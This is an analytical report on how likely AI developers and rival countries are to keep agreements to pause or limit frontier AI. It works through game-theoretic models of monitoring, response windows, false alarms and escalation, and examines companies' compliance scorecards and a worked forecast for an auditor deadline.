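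In this model, AI developers would need to see an enormous risk before mutual trust could sustain restraint. One reply is that the model includes only the gains that a reckless developer loses, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm its rivals as well. Suppose the risk is only 10%, but a disaster also reduces each developer's payoff by *L*. The race is then a Prisoner's Dilemma if *L* is between 3.5 and 17, and an assurance game if *L* is above 17. Two people who agree about the chance of a catastrophe may therefore disagree about which game the companies are in, because one thinks a catastrophe would be much worse. *L* includes only the harm that the companies themselves take into account, which may be far less than the harm to everyone.

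Another reply is that penalties can turn one game into the other. If breaking a pause yields a payoff of 3.5 when all the others comply and 2 when they don't, no level of trust makes compliance worthwhile. A penalty of 1 for any breach lowers those payoffs to 2.5 and 1, which brings the belief threshold back to 2/3.

Han and colleagues study penalties that apply only to developers who have promised to be safe. In their model, combining pledges with penalties for breaking them produced more safe conduct in the Prisoner's Dilemma range than punishment alone. It also left developers who hadn't pledged otherwise free to take risks when that was better for everyone. But if a company in a Prisoner's Dilemma faces no penalty or later retaliation, learning that its rivals are more likely to comply gives it no reason to do the same, and may even show it how much it could gain by breaching.

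## Monitoring, false alarms and how long an agreement lasts

In the examples so far, most parties have chosen only once whether to comply. A pause in AI development has to hold month after month, so small risks add up. Suppose each of the six companies has a 0.9 chance of complying in any given year, whatever the others do and whatever happened the year before. The chance that all six comply is 53% for one year but only 15% for three years (0.9¹⁸).

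Even this calculation treats the 0.9 as constant. A party with strong reason to comply in the first month may have less reason two years later, because cheating has become more profitable or harder to catch in time. An agreement can also collapse because one party wrongly concludes that another has cheated.

### Why the time to respond runs out

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries. Its key variable is the response window, the time a country has to detect and answer a secret breach before the breach becomes decisive.

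In Gan's example, the follower country is six months behind the leader. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's ideas, which account for 81% of its progress at the start. As the gap closes, the follower has fewer ideas left to pick up, so it would need 12 months, not six, to catch up if the leader stopped.

Suppose both countries pause. Their best AI models stay as they are, but both keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. In the model, quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research, so each country's capacity for research doubles every year. If the follower starts cheating a year into the pause, it has the same capability as when the pause began but twice the research capacity, and it catches up in 8.6 months. If it starts after two years, it needs only 5.7 months. An observer who compared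 the two countries' best AI models would see the same gap throughout the pause.

A fixed deadline for detecting breaches can therefore become useless. Inspectors who take ten months to find a breach are fast enough if it begins at the start of the pause, but if it begins a year later, the follower would overtake the leader before they found it.

### What keeps both countries in the agreement

The leader first proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both countries race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then decides whether to pause or secretly advance. Gan assumes these payoffs for each country, before the cost of monitoring:

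| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while its rival advances | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, but monitoring can change that. Gan measures its intensity by *m*, the average number of findings a month that inspectors would make about a country that was cheating. If the response window is *w* months, the chance of at least one finding in time is:

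P(detection in time) = 1 − e^(−*mw*)

With *m* at 0.05 and a window of 12 months, for example, it is 45%.

After a timely finding, the other country restarts its own programme and both race. The threat to do so is credible because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. A country that cheats therefore gets 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and 3.2 if not. It does at least as well by complying when:

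e^(−*mw*) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−*mw*)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

The deterrence condition requires a detection probability of at least 32%, or *mw* of at least 0.383. If the window *w* shrinks, *m* has to rise to compensate.

But monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*, and each gains only 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race. Because entry is voluntary, neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.056. This limit, called the participation condition, is about one finding every 18 months.

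Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. As the pause goes on, the cost of deterring the follower rises towards the 1.5 that each country gains, and then passes it:

| Month in which the follower starts cheating | Months it needs to catch up | Findings a month needed to deter it | Cost to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
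| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 |

In Gan's example, cooperation is possible until month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but neither country would agree to pay for them.

The date moves a long way when the assumptions change:

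| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

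Shared safety research helps because it makes a joint pause safer and therefore more valuable. Gan reduces the assumed risk of catastrophe during cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the payoff of a joint pause to 2.6. Each country is then less tempted to cheat and would pay more for monitoring, and the critical window falls to 5.44 months.

Gan's example is a pause planned for 36 months. Unlike the other figures, 31.8 is the month after which the follower would no longer have time to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would stay supportable for as long as the model applies.

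A pause of less than 12 months has the same protection from the start, because the leader will restart before the follower can catch up, even if the follower cheats from the first day. But a renewal at month 12 would have to last less than 8.6 months to be equally safe, and later renewals would have to be even shorter.

Governments have written much longer terms into arms treaties. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had a 15-year limit with a possible five-year extension. Either country could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes a verified five-year pause by the United States and China, from 2035 to 2040. Five years is well beyond every date in Gan's example, so such a pause would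 need cheaper monitoring, further safeguards or slower growth in computing power.

### "Supportable" is not a probability

In Gan's model, cooperation is supportable when complying can be each country's best choice if it expects the other to comply. Racing is also an equilibrium from the first day, because a country that expects its rival to advance does better by advancing too. A forecaster therefore can't assume the agreement will hold until month 18.9.

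With the cheapest monitoring that meets the deterrence condition, a country certain that its rival will comply is indifferent between complying and cheating. If it has any doubt, it does better by cheating, so its belief threshold is 1. At the start of the pause, buying as much monitoring as both countries would accept lowers the threshold to about 0.36, but the monitoring costs each country everything it gains from the pause.

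Monitoring can also deter a breach that would probably succeed. At the deterrence threshold, cheating would succeed about 68% of the time, and a country complies only because the 32% chance of losing the benefits of the pause is enough to outweigh the prize. Even with the most monitoring that both countries would pay for at the start, cheating would succeed 51% of the time. To reduce that to 10%, they would need 0.19 findings a month, which would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what the pause is worth to it. A government that misjudged its own interests, or was willing to gamble, could therefore cheat and have a good chance of succeeding.

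The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide the choice of values for survival and strategic control. The game assumes a 40% risk of catastrophe if both countries race and 10% if both pause. The paper's own scenario, given elsewhere, puts these risks at 80% and 2.3%. With those figures, a race at the start would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to a breach, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Cooperation could be supported only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, cooperation is worth too little to justify the monitoring after month 0.1.

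How long an agreement lasts also depends on what makes a breach decisive. Gan assumes that the leader loses its position as soon as the follower overtakes it. But in the example, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. If only being first to build that AI mattered, a breach by the follower wouldn't be decisive. The leader might also cheat, and Gan fixes the time available to respond to that at 12 months. If that time also shrinks as computing power grows, the last supportable date can fall to month 12.4.

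There is more evidence on the cost of monitoring, but it isn't in the units the game uses. In the example, monitoring uses up 57% of each country's gain even at the start. In their summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox put the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, which would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. If that is right, the real cost could be far lower than Gan assumes, and the pause could last longer. But Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, and a government may worry more about what inspectors would learn.

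Checks at declared sites also don't reveal undeclared ones. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare, but finding those sites from outside is harder. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the facilities for only 15% of the total. Inspectors with access to sales records and buildings should do better than researchers using public sources, but *m* is probably still much lower for a small hidden site than for a large declared one.

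A hidden programme would also be slower, because it would have less computing power if confined to hidden chips. Gan assumes instead that a cheating follower can run its whole normal programme in secret. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter extends its initial catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months. A programme hidden on fewer chips is therefore harder to find, but inspectors have more time to find it before the follower catches up.

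### A simpler test of stability

Aarne and Petrie (2025) use a simpler model to address the same question in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Their report is about devices, built alongside AI chips, that could prove to outsiders what the chips had been used for, or block forbidden uses. In their model, two powers have an agreement and must decide whether to keep to it.

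The model has three inputs. *W* is the value of winning an AI race, where continued cooperation is worth 1. The chance that a race ends in catastrophe is *c*, and the chance that the first country to defect wins the race, if there is no catastrophe, is *p*. Losing the race is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. Neither country gains by defecting first if:

*W* × (1 − *c*) × *p* < 1

Aarne and Petrie assume that *W* is at most 1.5 and *c* is at least 0.1. The agreement is then stable if *p* is below 0.74, so a country would need roughly three-to-one odds of winning before it gained by defecting. They think it plausible that their devices could reveal a breach fast enough to prevent such odds. In this case, cooperation is an assurance game, and the prospect of a race is enough to deter defection without any further penalty.

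The result is sensitive to the value of winning. If *W* is 2 and *c* stays at 0.1, *p* must be below 0.56, which leaves little room for a head start. Aarne and Petrie also say that cooperation is stable for any *p* if *c* exceeds 1/*W*, but their inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/*W*. These thresholds are equal only when *W* is 2. If winning is worth four times as much as cooperating, the risk of catastrophe would have to exceed 75%, not the 25% implied by their statement.

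They acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to a rival than be destroyed, which makes defection more attractive than it is in the model. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on *p* would fall from 0.74 to 0.68.

The model doesn't include the cost of monitoring or the passage of time. It represents detection only through *p*, which may change during a pause. As computing power accumulates, each undetected month of cheating should produce a larger lead, so *p* should rise. An agreement could therefore pass the test in its first year and fail it in its third, even if *W* and *c* stayed the same.

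Aarne and Petrie use *p* to compare designs. If the devices only verify what each country does, both countries can still use their chips freely, so either can respond immediately if it detects a breach. If the devices enforce rules, cheating is harder, but a country that found a way around them could race ahead while its rival's chips were still locked. They therefore judge that verification is likely to be more stable, although an agreement that relied on it could break down very quickly and lead to a dangerous race.

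### Alarms when nobody has cheated

Gan assumes that every finding is true. Aarne and Petrie assume that the agreement collapses once a country detects a defection, but note that real states would also face a range of merely suspicious behaviour. Inspectors can raise a false alarm or miss a violation, as Rothenstein and Zamir set out in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*. An inspector who acts on weaker evidence will miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms. Weak evidence is common in AI agreements. For example, a missing shipment of chips may have been lost on the way, or the chips may be running in a secret data centre.

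Suppose that all parties comply, but each has a 0.5% chance every month of triggering a false alarm, independently of the others, and any alarm ends the agreement. (The 0.5% is illustrative, like the 0.9.) The chance that *n* parties get through *t* months is:

P(no false alarm) = 0.995^(*nt*)

The chance of no false alarm over 24 months is 79% with two parties and 49% with six. Over five years it is 55% with two and 16% with six. Each party has an 89% chance of avoiding a false alarm for two years, which is close to the 90% compliance rate in the running example. So an agreement among six parties that never cheat can be slightly less likely to hold for two years than one among six independent parties that each comply 90% of the time.

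As with breaches, the probability that the agreement lasts depends on what the false alarms have in common and on the success rule. If one faulty type of sensor caused every false alarm and always set off alarms for all six parties at once, the agreement would last 24 months with probability 0.89. If the alarms are independent, each one removes only the accused party, and five parties are enough, the probability is 0.86.

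The risk of a false alarm can also make cheating more attractive before any alarm occurs. Two countries that plan a 36-month pause would have a 30% chance of at least one false alarm. Suppose that, in Gan's example, an alarm leaves both with the race payoff of 1.0. An honest pause is then worth about 2.05 on average instead of 2.5, so each country has less to lose by cheating. If the payoff from successful cheating is unchanged, the critical window rises from 6.89 months to about 19. That is longer than the 12 months available at the start, so the countries would never begin the pause. This calculation is rough, since an alarm in month 35 would do less damage than one in month 1, but it shows how much Gan's dates depend on the assumption that findings are truthful.

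### Responding in steps

The obvious remedy is to check an alarm before acting on it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence. The verifying party could begin by asking for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts of the kind arms control scholars have recommended. It could then investigate the suspected facility or staff, and then use more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows. In an emergency, it could demand that the suspect switch off some or all of its AI computing clusters during the investigation.

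Suppose that a review takes one month and correctly dismisses nine in ten false alarms, but also wrongly dismisses one in ten real findings. Another option is to do nothing after a first alarm and end the agreement only if the same party triggers a second. The table compares these rules. Its last column uses the cheapest monitoring that would deter cheating at the start of Gan's example, when the window is 12 months:

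| Rule | Two honest parties last 24 months | Six honest parties last 24 months | Chance of catching a cheat in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm ends the agreement | 0.79 | 0.49 | 32% |
| A one-month review comes first | 0.98 | 0.93 | 27% |
| Only a second alarm about the same party ends it | 0.99 | 0.96 | 6% |

The two milder rules protect honest parties about equally well but deter cheating to very different degrees. Cheating is worthwhile if the chance of detection is below 32%. To bring detection back up to that level, the countries would need about 21% more monitoring with the review, which they could afford at the start. If they waited for a second alarm, they would need three times as much monitoring, which would cost each country about 2.6, more than the 1.5 the pause is worth.

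In Gan's original model, no finding is false, so a review only shortens the time during which cooperation is supportable. A month's delay alone moves the last supportable date from month 18.9 to month 14.8. Once false alarms are possible, whether the pause begins at all can depend on having the same review. With false alarms at 0.5% a month, cooperation in Gan's example would never be supportable without a review, but the review in the table would make it supportable until roughly month 8.

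The parties could also soften the response. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests applying a penalty in part, or only with some probability, so that no party can commit a serious violation through a series of ambiguous ones. This is better than ignoring each incident, but it deters less than a full response. If a country in Gan's example restarted after only half of all findings, it would need twice as much monitoring to deter its rival, which is more than either would pay for.

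Experiments give some support to patience with apparent violations. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012), people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which noise sometimes changed a player's intended action. Where the payoffs made sustained cooperation possible, successful players did not retaliate after a first defection, and many tried to return to cooperation after punishing someone. But a player who overlooked a real defection could respond in a later round, while a country that overlooks a secret training programme may not get another chance. Patience is therefore safer when an audit report is late, which does limited damage even if the delay was deliberate, than when there is evidence of hidden training.

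For the more dangerous kind of breach, a temporary shutdown can make it less risky to take time to investigate. A suspect whose clusters are off can't use them to close the gap during the month of review. But the shutdown would be expensive for an innocent party, and it wouldn't stop a programme running at a site the inspectors hadn't found.

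## What the compliance records of AI developers can supply

The examples so far have assumed a compliance rate for each company. A forecaster assessing a real agreement has to estimate those rates, and the obvious evidence is how the companies have treated their earlier promises. Researchers have scored AI developers' promises and safety practices several times since 2023, but none of the scores is a compliance rate.

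### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect their model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish what their models can and can't do.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from their wording. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether a company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. A company earned a point if its own public documents up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. The researchers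 ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52% in their published abstract and 53% in their detailed results. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. Scores were especially low for model-weight security, averaging 17% in the abstract and 23% in the detailed results. That six-point difference comes entirely from three yes-or-no judgements about Palantir, one of the 16 companies, which has full marks in the results table but is listed in the text among 11 companies with zero.

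The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for everyone else. These comparisons are nearly the same, because the July signatories were the six Forum members plus Inflection, which scored 37%. The data therefore can't show whether signing early, joining the Forum or being a large AI developer goes with a higher score. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the gap is weak evidence of which companies are more likely to keep a promise that would force them to change.

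### Newer scorecards

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the documents in which 12 developers set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. It used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave more credit for firm promises than for phrases like "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best provisions anyone had adopted would have scored 54%. Anthropic's score predates the February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

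The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published a newer scorecard, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in July. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. They used their own judgement to weight public evidence up to 3 June and some companies' answers to a survey, and the institute averaged their assessments. Anthropic received a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

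Five of the six signatories of the White House Accord appear in at least two of these scorecards:

| | Wang and colleagues: share of indicators met | Stelling and colleagues: strength of written framework | Future of Life Institute: overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |

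The rankings are similar, but the scores differ. Anthropic gets 0.80 in one column and 0.34 in the next, and neither is the probability that it will keep a promise. The rankings also depend on what the assessors count. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's document contains more explicit commitments. They note that another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

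### What a score measures

Wang and colleagues measured the share of criteria for which they could find public evidence. A score of zero may mean that a company broke its promise, or that it kept it but published nothing about it. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company has good reason not to describe in detail how it protects its model weights.

The scores can also be too generous. On marking AI-generated content, 14 of the 16 companies received full marks, many because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. The researchers also gave credit for steps in the right direction even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.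 Since some scores are too low and others too high, a forecaster can't treat 52% as a lower limit on how often the companies complied.

Whether a company answers the Future of Life Institute's survey may also affect its grade. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, four companies did not answer, including all three that failed. These companies may have had little to report, or their grades may have suffered because reviewers had less information. Mistral told AFP that the institute's approach doesn't suit the way it develops models.

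Multiplying Wang and colleagues' scores for the five companies in the table, which treats the companies as independent, gives 17%. In fact, all five met 10 of the 30 indicators, or 33%. Much of this apparently strong positive dependence arises because some indicators are easy for almost everyone and others are hard. Four of the ten concern marking AI-generated content. Morrow's data on wars had the same problem, since two armies could both avoid poison gas without reacting to each other. Neither 17% nor 33% is the chance that all five companies will keep their next promise.

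### Promises that nobody has had to keep

Some of the most important promises apply only in an emergency. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls this a strong pre-commitment. But a company whose models never reach the threshold cannot break the promise, so it keeps a clean record without giving anything up. None of the 30 White House indicators tests a promise of this kind.

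Suppose, for illustration, that one company would honour such a promise 95% of the time and another only half the time, and that each has a 5% chance every year of facing the situation the promise covers. After three years, the reliable company has a 99% chance of a clean record and the unreliable one has a 93% chance. A forecaster who initially thought a company was equally likely to be either kind would, after three clean years, be only 52% confident that it was the reliable kind.

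A company can also change a promise before it has to act on it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached dangerous capabilities. A record that lists only broken promises would omit all four changes, although each makes a future pause less likely. But a change is not a breach if the company had reserved the right to revise its policy. The record should therefore list withdrawn and weakened promises separately, with the date of each change.

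### Easy promises

Companies influence what they promise. Each developer writes its own safety framework, and the White House said the companies had "chosen to undertake" the 2023 commitments. A company that prefers to promise what it already does will have a good compliance record, but that record will be a poor guide to how it treats a promise that is burdensome to keep.

Suppose a company makes ten promises. Nine are to do things it would do anyway, and it has a 96% chance of keeping each. The tenth is burdensome, and it has a 36% chance of keeping that one. On average it keeps 90% of its promises, the same rate as in the running example. If six such companies then agree to something as burdensome as the tenth promise, the chance that all of them comply is at most 36%, however their conduct is linked. If each company's compliance is independent of the others', the chance is about 0.2%.

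The White House results are consistent with this pattern but don't prove it. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues say market forces clearly encourage. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government, which required sharing something not already public. But the less popular indicators were also harder for outsiders to check, so some of the difference may come from missing evidence. And nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report whether a commitment changed their conduct, which would help to distinguish demanding promises from easy ones.

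A company's record on easy promises is still useful for predicting how it will treat another easy promise. For example, if a company already employs external auditors, its record of publishing audit reports may be a fair guide to whether it will publish the next one. But a forecaster would be wrong to apply the same rate to a promise of a six-month pause.

### Records made under other conditions

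A company's compliance record also depends on conditions during the years it covers. In the earlier model of calm and stressful years, each company complies 98% of the time in a calm year. If all the records come from calm years, a forecaster will estimate each company's compliance rate at 98% and the chance that all six comply at 89%. The correct figure was 72%, and more records from calm years would make the forecaster more confident in the 89% estimate without correcting it.

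A company's compliance record can also fail to show how it reacts to its rivals. If the first company in the earlier chain of followers has always complied, the second company's record will show 95% compliance but provide no evidence of how it would respond to a breach by the first.

AI developers' compliance records seem to depend on what their rivals do. According to the Future of Life Institute, some companies that weakened their pause pledges cited conditions about competitors. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. For example, if each company promises only to add no more risk than its rivals already create, all of them can keep their promises while the total risk grows.

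The political situation also changed. The White House study covers documents published up to December 2024, when the administration that had obtained the commitments was still in office and had said it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities. The government later rescinded that administration's executive order on AI, although the commitments remained. The same company might treat a similar promise differently under a government less interested in it.

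### Errors that several scores share

Even if somebody could turn the scores into compliance rates, those rates would contain errors, and an assessor who judged all the companies would probably make similar errors about each. This affects how confident a forecaster should be in an estimate of joint success.

Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, measured the effect in a different setting. Their "compliance score" combines measures of an AI model's accuracy, robustness and explainability, and has nothing to do with companies keeping promises. They scored two models that assess borrowers' credit risk, and multiplied the results to get a score for a system that uses both:

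0.913 × 0.906 = 0.827

Sokolov and colleagues tested both models on the same 300 loan records. If those records are unusually easy, both scores will be too high, and multiplying them will compound the errors. To estimate how strongly the errors were correlated, the researchers redrew the test records at random 2,000 times and scored both models on each new set. They found a correlation of 0.71.

Accounting for the dependence between errors, the 95% interval for the combined score runs from 0.787 to 0.867. If the errors were independent, it would run from 0.796 to 0.857. Assuming independence makes the interval 23.6% too narrow. A regulator that required a score of at least 0.79 would pass the system on the narrower interval, but could not tell from the wider one whether the system met the requirement.

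Sokolov and colleagues give a general formula for this. If *n* scores contribute equally to the uncertainty and the average correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then:

correct width / width assuming independence = √(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With two scores and a correlation of 0.712, the ratio is 1.31, which gives the 23.6%. Six scores with the same correlation would give a ratio of 2.14, so an interval that assumed independence would be less than half as wide as it should be. Shared test data can also have the opposite effect. When Sokolov and colleagues combined the three measures for a single credit model, some of the errors were negatively correlated, and assuming independence usually made the interval slightly too wide.

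Assessments of AI companies have similar sources of shared error. Two people initially scored all 16 companies in the White House study, and the same seven reviewers graded the companies in the Future of Life Institute's index. If either group read a vague promise too generously for one company, it probably did the same for the others.

Suppose an assessor gives each of six companies a 90% chance of complying, but the true chance for each is equally likely to be 85% or 95%, and the companies act independently. If the assessor has made the same error about all six, the chance that they all comply is either 38% or 74%. If the six errors are unrelated, some will probably cancel out, and the chance that all six comply will be between 47% and 59% in about four cases out of five.

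Correlated errors are different from correlated conduct. Companies whose conduct is linked tend to breach at the same time, even if an assessor knows their individual breach rates exactly. An assessor's errors can be correlated even when the companies don't influence each other and share no pressures. Better measurement can reduce those errors, but it can't remove a link between the companies' conduct.

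Correlated conduct can change an estimate of joint success much more than correlated errors, which mainly widen the range around it. In the example, averaging 38% and 74% gives 56%, only slightly above the 53% from multiplying six rates of 0.9. At the same rates, correlated conduct could put the figure anywhere from 40% to 90%. A forecaster who sees that one assessor gave six companies similar scores learns very little about whether they would breach together.

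### Records that would help

The companies' Seoul promises come closer to providing a usable record, because one promise had a deadline. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the organisations that agreed to them, including some that joined later. According to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, they agreed to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in France in February 2025.

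By late 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The other eight included all three Chinese signatories. An agreement that needed all 20 to publish would have failed. But 60% is the share of companies that published a framework, not the compliance rate of any one company. Each company had only one deadline, so the record doesn't show whether a company that met it nearly always keeps such promises or just happened to keep this one.

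The count also depends on what qualifies. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, included xAI in an early list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, based on a draft. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI published the final version in August 2025, without the draft's specific capability thresholds. xAI's Grok 4 model, released a month earlier, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities. The result was much worse in a stricter count by The Midas Project, which tracked the 16 original signatories and concluded that most had failed to meet every part of the promise (Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, 2025).

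A forecaster would learn far more from many deadlines for the same obligation. Model releases can serve as such deadlines. xAI committed in its framework to sharing the results of its safety evaluations, but Stelling and colleagues report that it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually give such results. If several companies made the same promise, each release would test it again, and a list of releases would show which companies had kept it and when.

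The dates of missed deadlines matter because they can reveal dependence between companies. If six companies each miss one of ten quarterly deadlines, each has a compliance rate of 90%, whether or not they all miss the same one. A table with a row for each deadline and a column for each company would show how often they all complied.

Such a table should also give the wording in force at each deadline, whether any condition had been met, what the other companies had recently done, and who checked the result. Without the wording, a forecaster might mistake a weaker promise for better compliance. Forecasters also need the order of events to judge whether one company was following another.

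Repeating a general scorecard isn't enough to show whether a developer's conduct has changed. The Future of Life Institute publishes its index about twice a year, but the first edition covered six companies and the latest covers nine. Stelling and colleagues describe an earlier edition with 33 indicators, while the latest has 37. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C between the last two editions, which may reflect a change in its conduct, the evidence or the reviewers' judgment.

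The White House Accord could start a better compliance record, since its six signatories share deadlines on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027. Two deadlines are too few to estimate a company's compliance rate, let alone how compliance is linked between companies. Even if a company met nine of ten similar deadlines, a standard 95% confidence interval for its compliance rate would run from about 56% to more than 99%.

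Laws may produce records that companies don't control. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. Rulings under the law would provide dated findings about named companies. But the threat of a fine also gives a company a reason to promise less, and Stelling and colleagues say it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

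## How to build an estimate, and which assumptions an agreement must state

With so little to go on in AI developers' records, a forecaster has to supply most of the inputs by judgement. Those judgements are easier to check if the forecaster makes them in a fixed order:

1. Write down the success rule, including what counts as complying and who decides.
2. List the shared causes that could affect several parties at once, and give each a probability.
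3. For each state of the world that those causes could produce, estimate each party's chance of complying, given what it will have seen the others do.
4. Multiply within each state, then average over the states.
5. Report the result with a range, next to the bounds that the compliance rates alone impose.
6. Change the inputs one at a time to see which moves the answer most.

### The Accord's deadline for auditors

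The White House Accord's deadline for hiring external auditors, 31 December 2026, has not yet passed and offers a simple case to practise on.

The first step is already difficult because the commitment is worded differently in different sources. In the White House statement that CNA reported, each company is to "hire an external auditor". Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the Accord itself as a commitment to work with an independent external "auditor or evaluator", with no common auditor and no single testing method. Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access in September, so they may have little left to do under the looser wording, but a research group that tests models might not count as an auditor under the stricter one.

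The forecaster has to choose a rule for judging whether the commitment held, because no court will decide. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that the Accord is not legally enforceable, and Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls it "nonbinding". The rule could be, for example, that all six companies have publicly confirmed a signed contract with an outside auditor or evaluator by the end of 31 December. A company that hired an auditor in secret would fail this test, but everyone could agree on the result.

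For the second step, suppose that the main shared cause is whether the White House keeps pressing the companies through December. For the third, suppose that Anthropic and OpenAI act first and the other four react only to them. All the numbers below are illustrative and are not judgements about the companies:

| Chance that each company complies | White House keeps pressing (probability 0.8) | White House loses interest (probability 0.2) |
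|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| The other four, if Anthropic and OpenAI have both complied | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| The other four, if either has not | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The chance that all six comply is then:

0.8 × 0.98² × 0.95⁴ + 0.2 × 0.95² × 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.626 + 0.057 ≈ 0.68

These inputs imply overall compliance rates of 0.974 for Anthropic and OpenAI and 0.902 for each of the others. Multiplying the six rates would give a 0.63 chance that all six comply, but this assumes that the companies act independently. Without that assumption, the rates alone only place the chance between 0.56 and 0.90. If only five companies need to comply, the chance of success is 0.91.

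The next table changes one input at a time, first to a pessimistic value and then to an optimistic one:

| Input changed | All six comply | At least five comply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Chance that the White House loses interest: 0.4 or 0.1 | 0.58 or 0.73 | 0.85 or 0.94 |
| The other four under pressure, after both leaders comply: 0.90 or 0.98 | 0.56 or 0.77 | 0.88 or 0.92 |
| The other four without pressure, after both leaders comply: 0.60 or 0.90 | 0.65 or 0.74 | 0.86 or 0.95 |
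| Anthropic and OpenAI under pressure: 0.95 or 0.99 | 0.65 or 0.70 | 0.89 or 0.92 |
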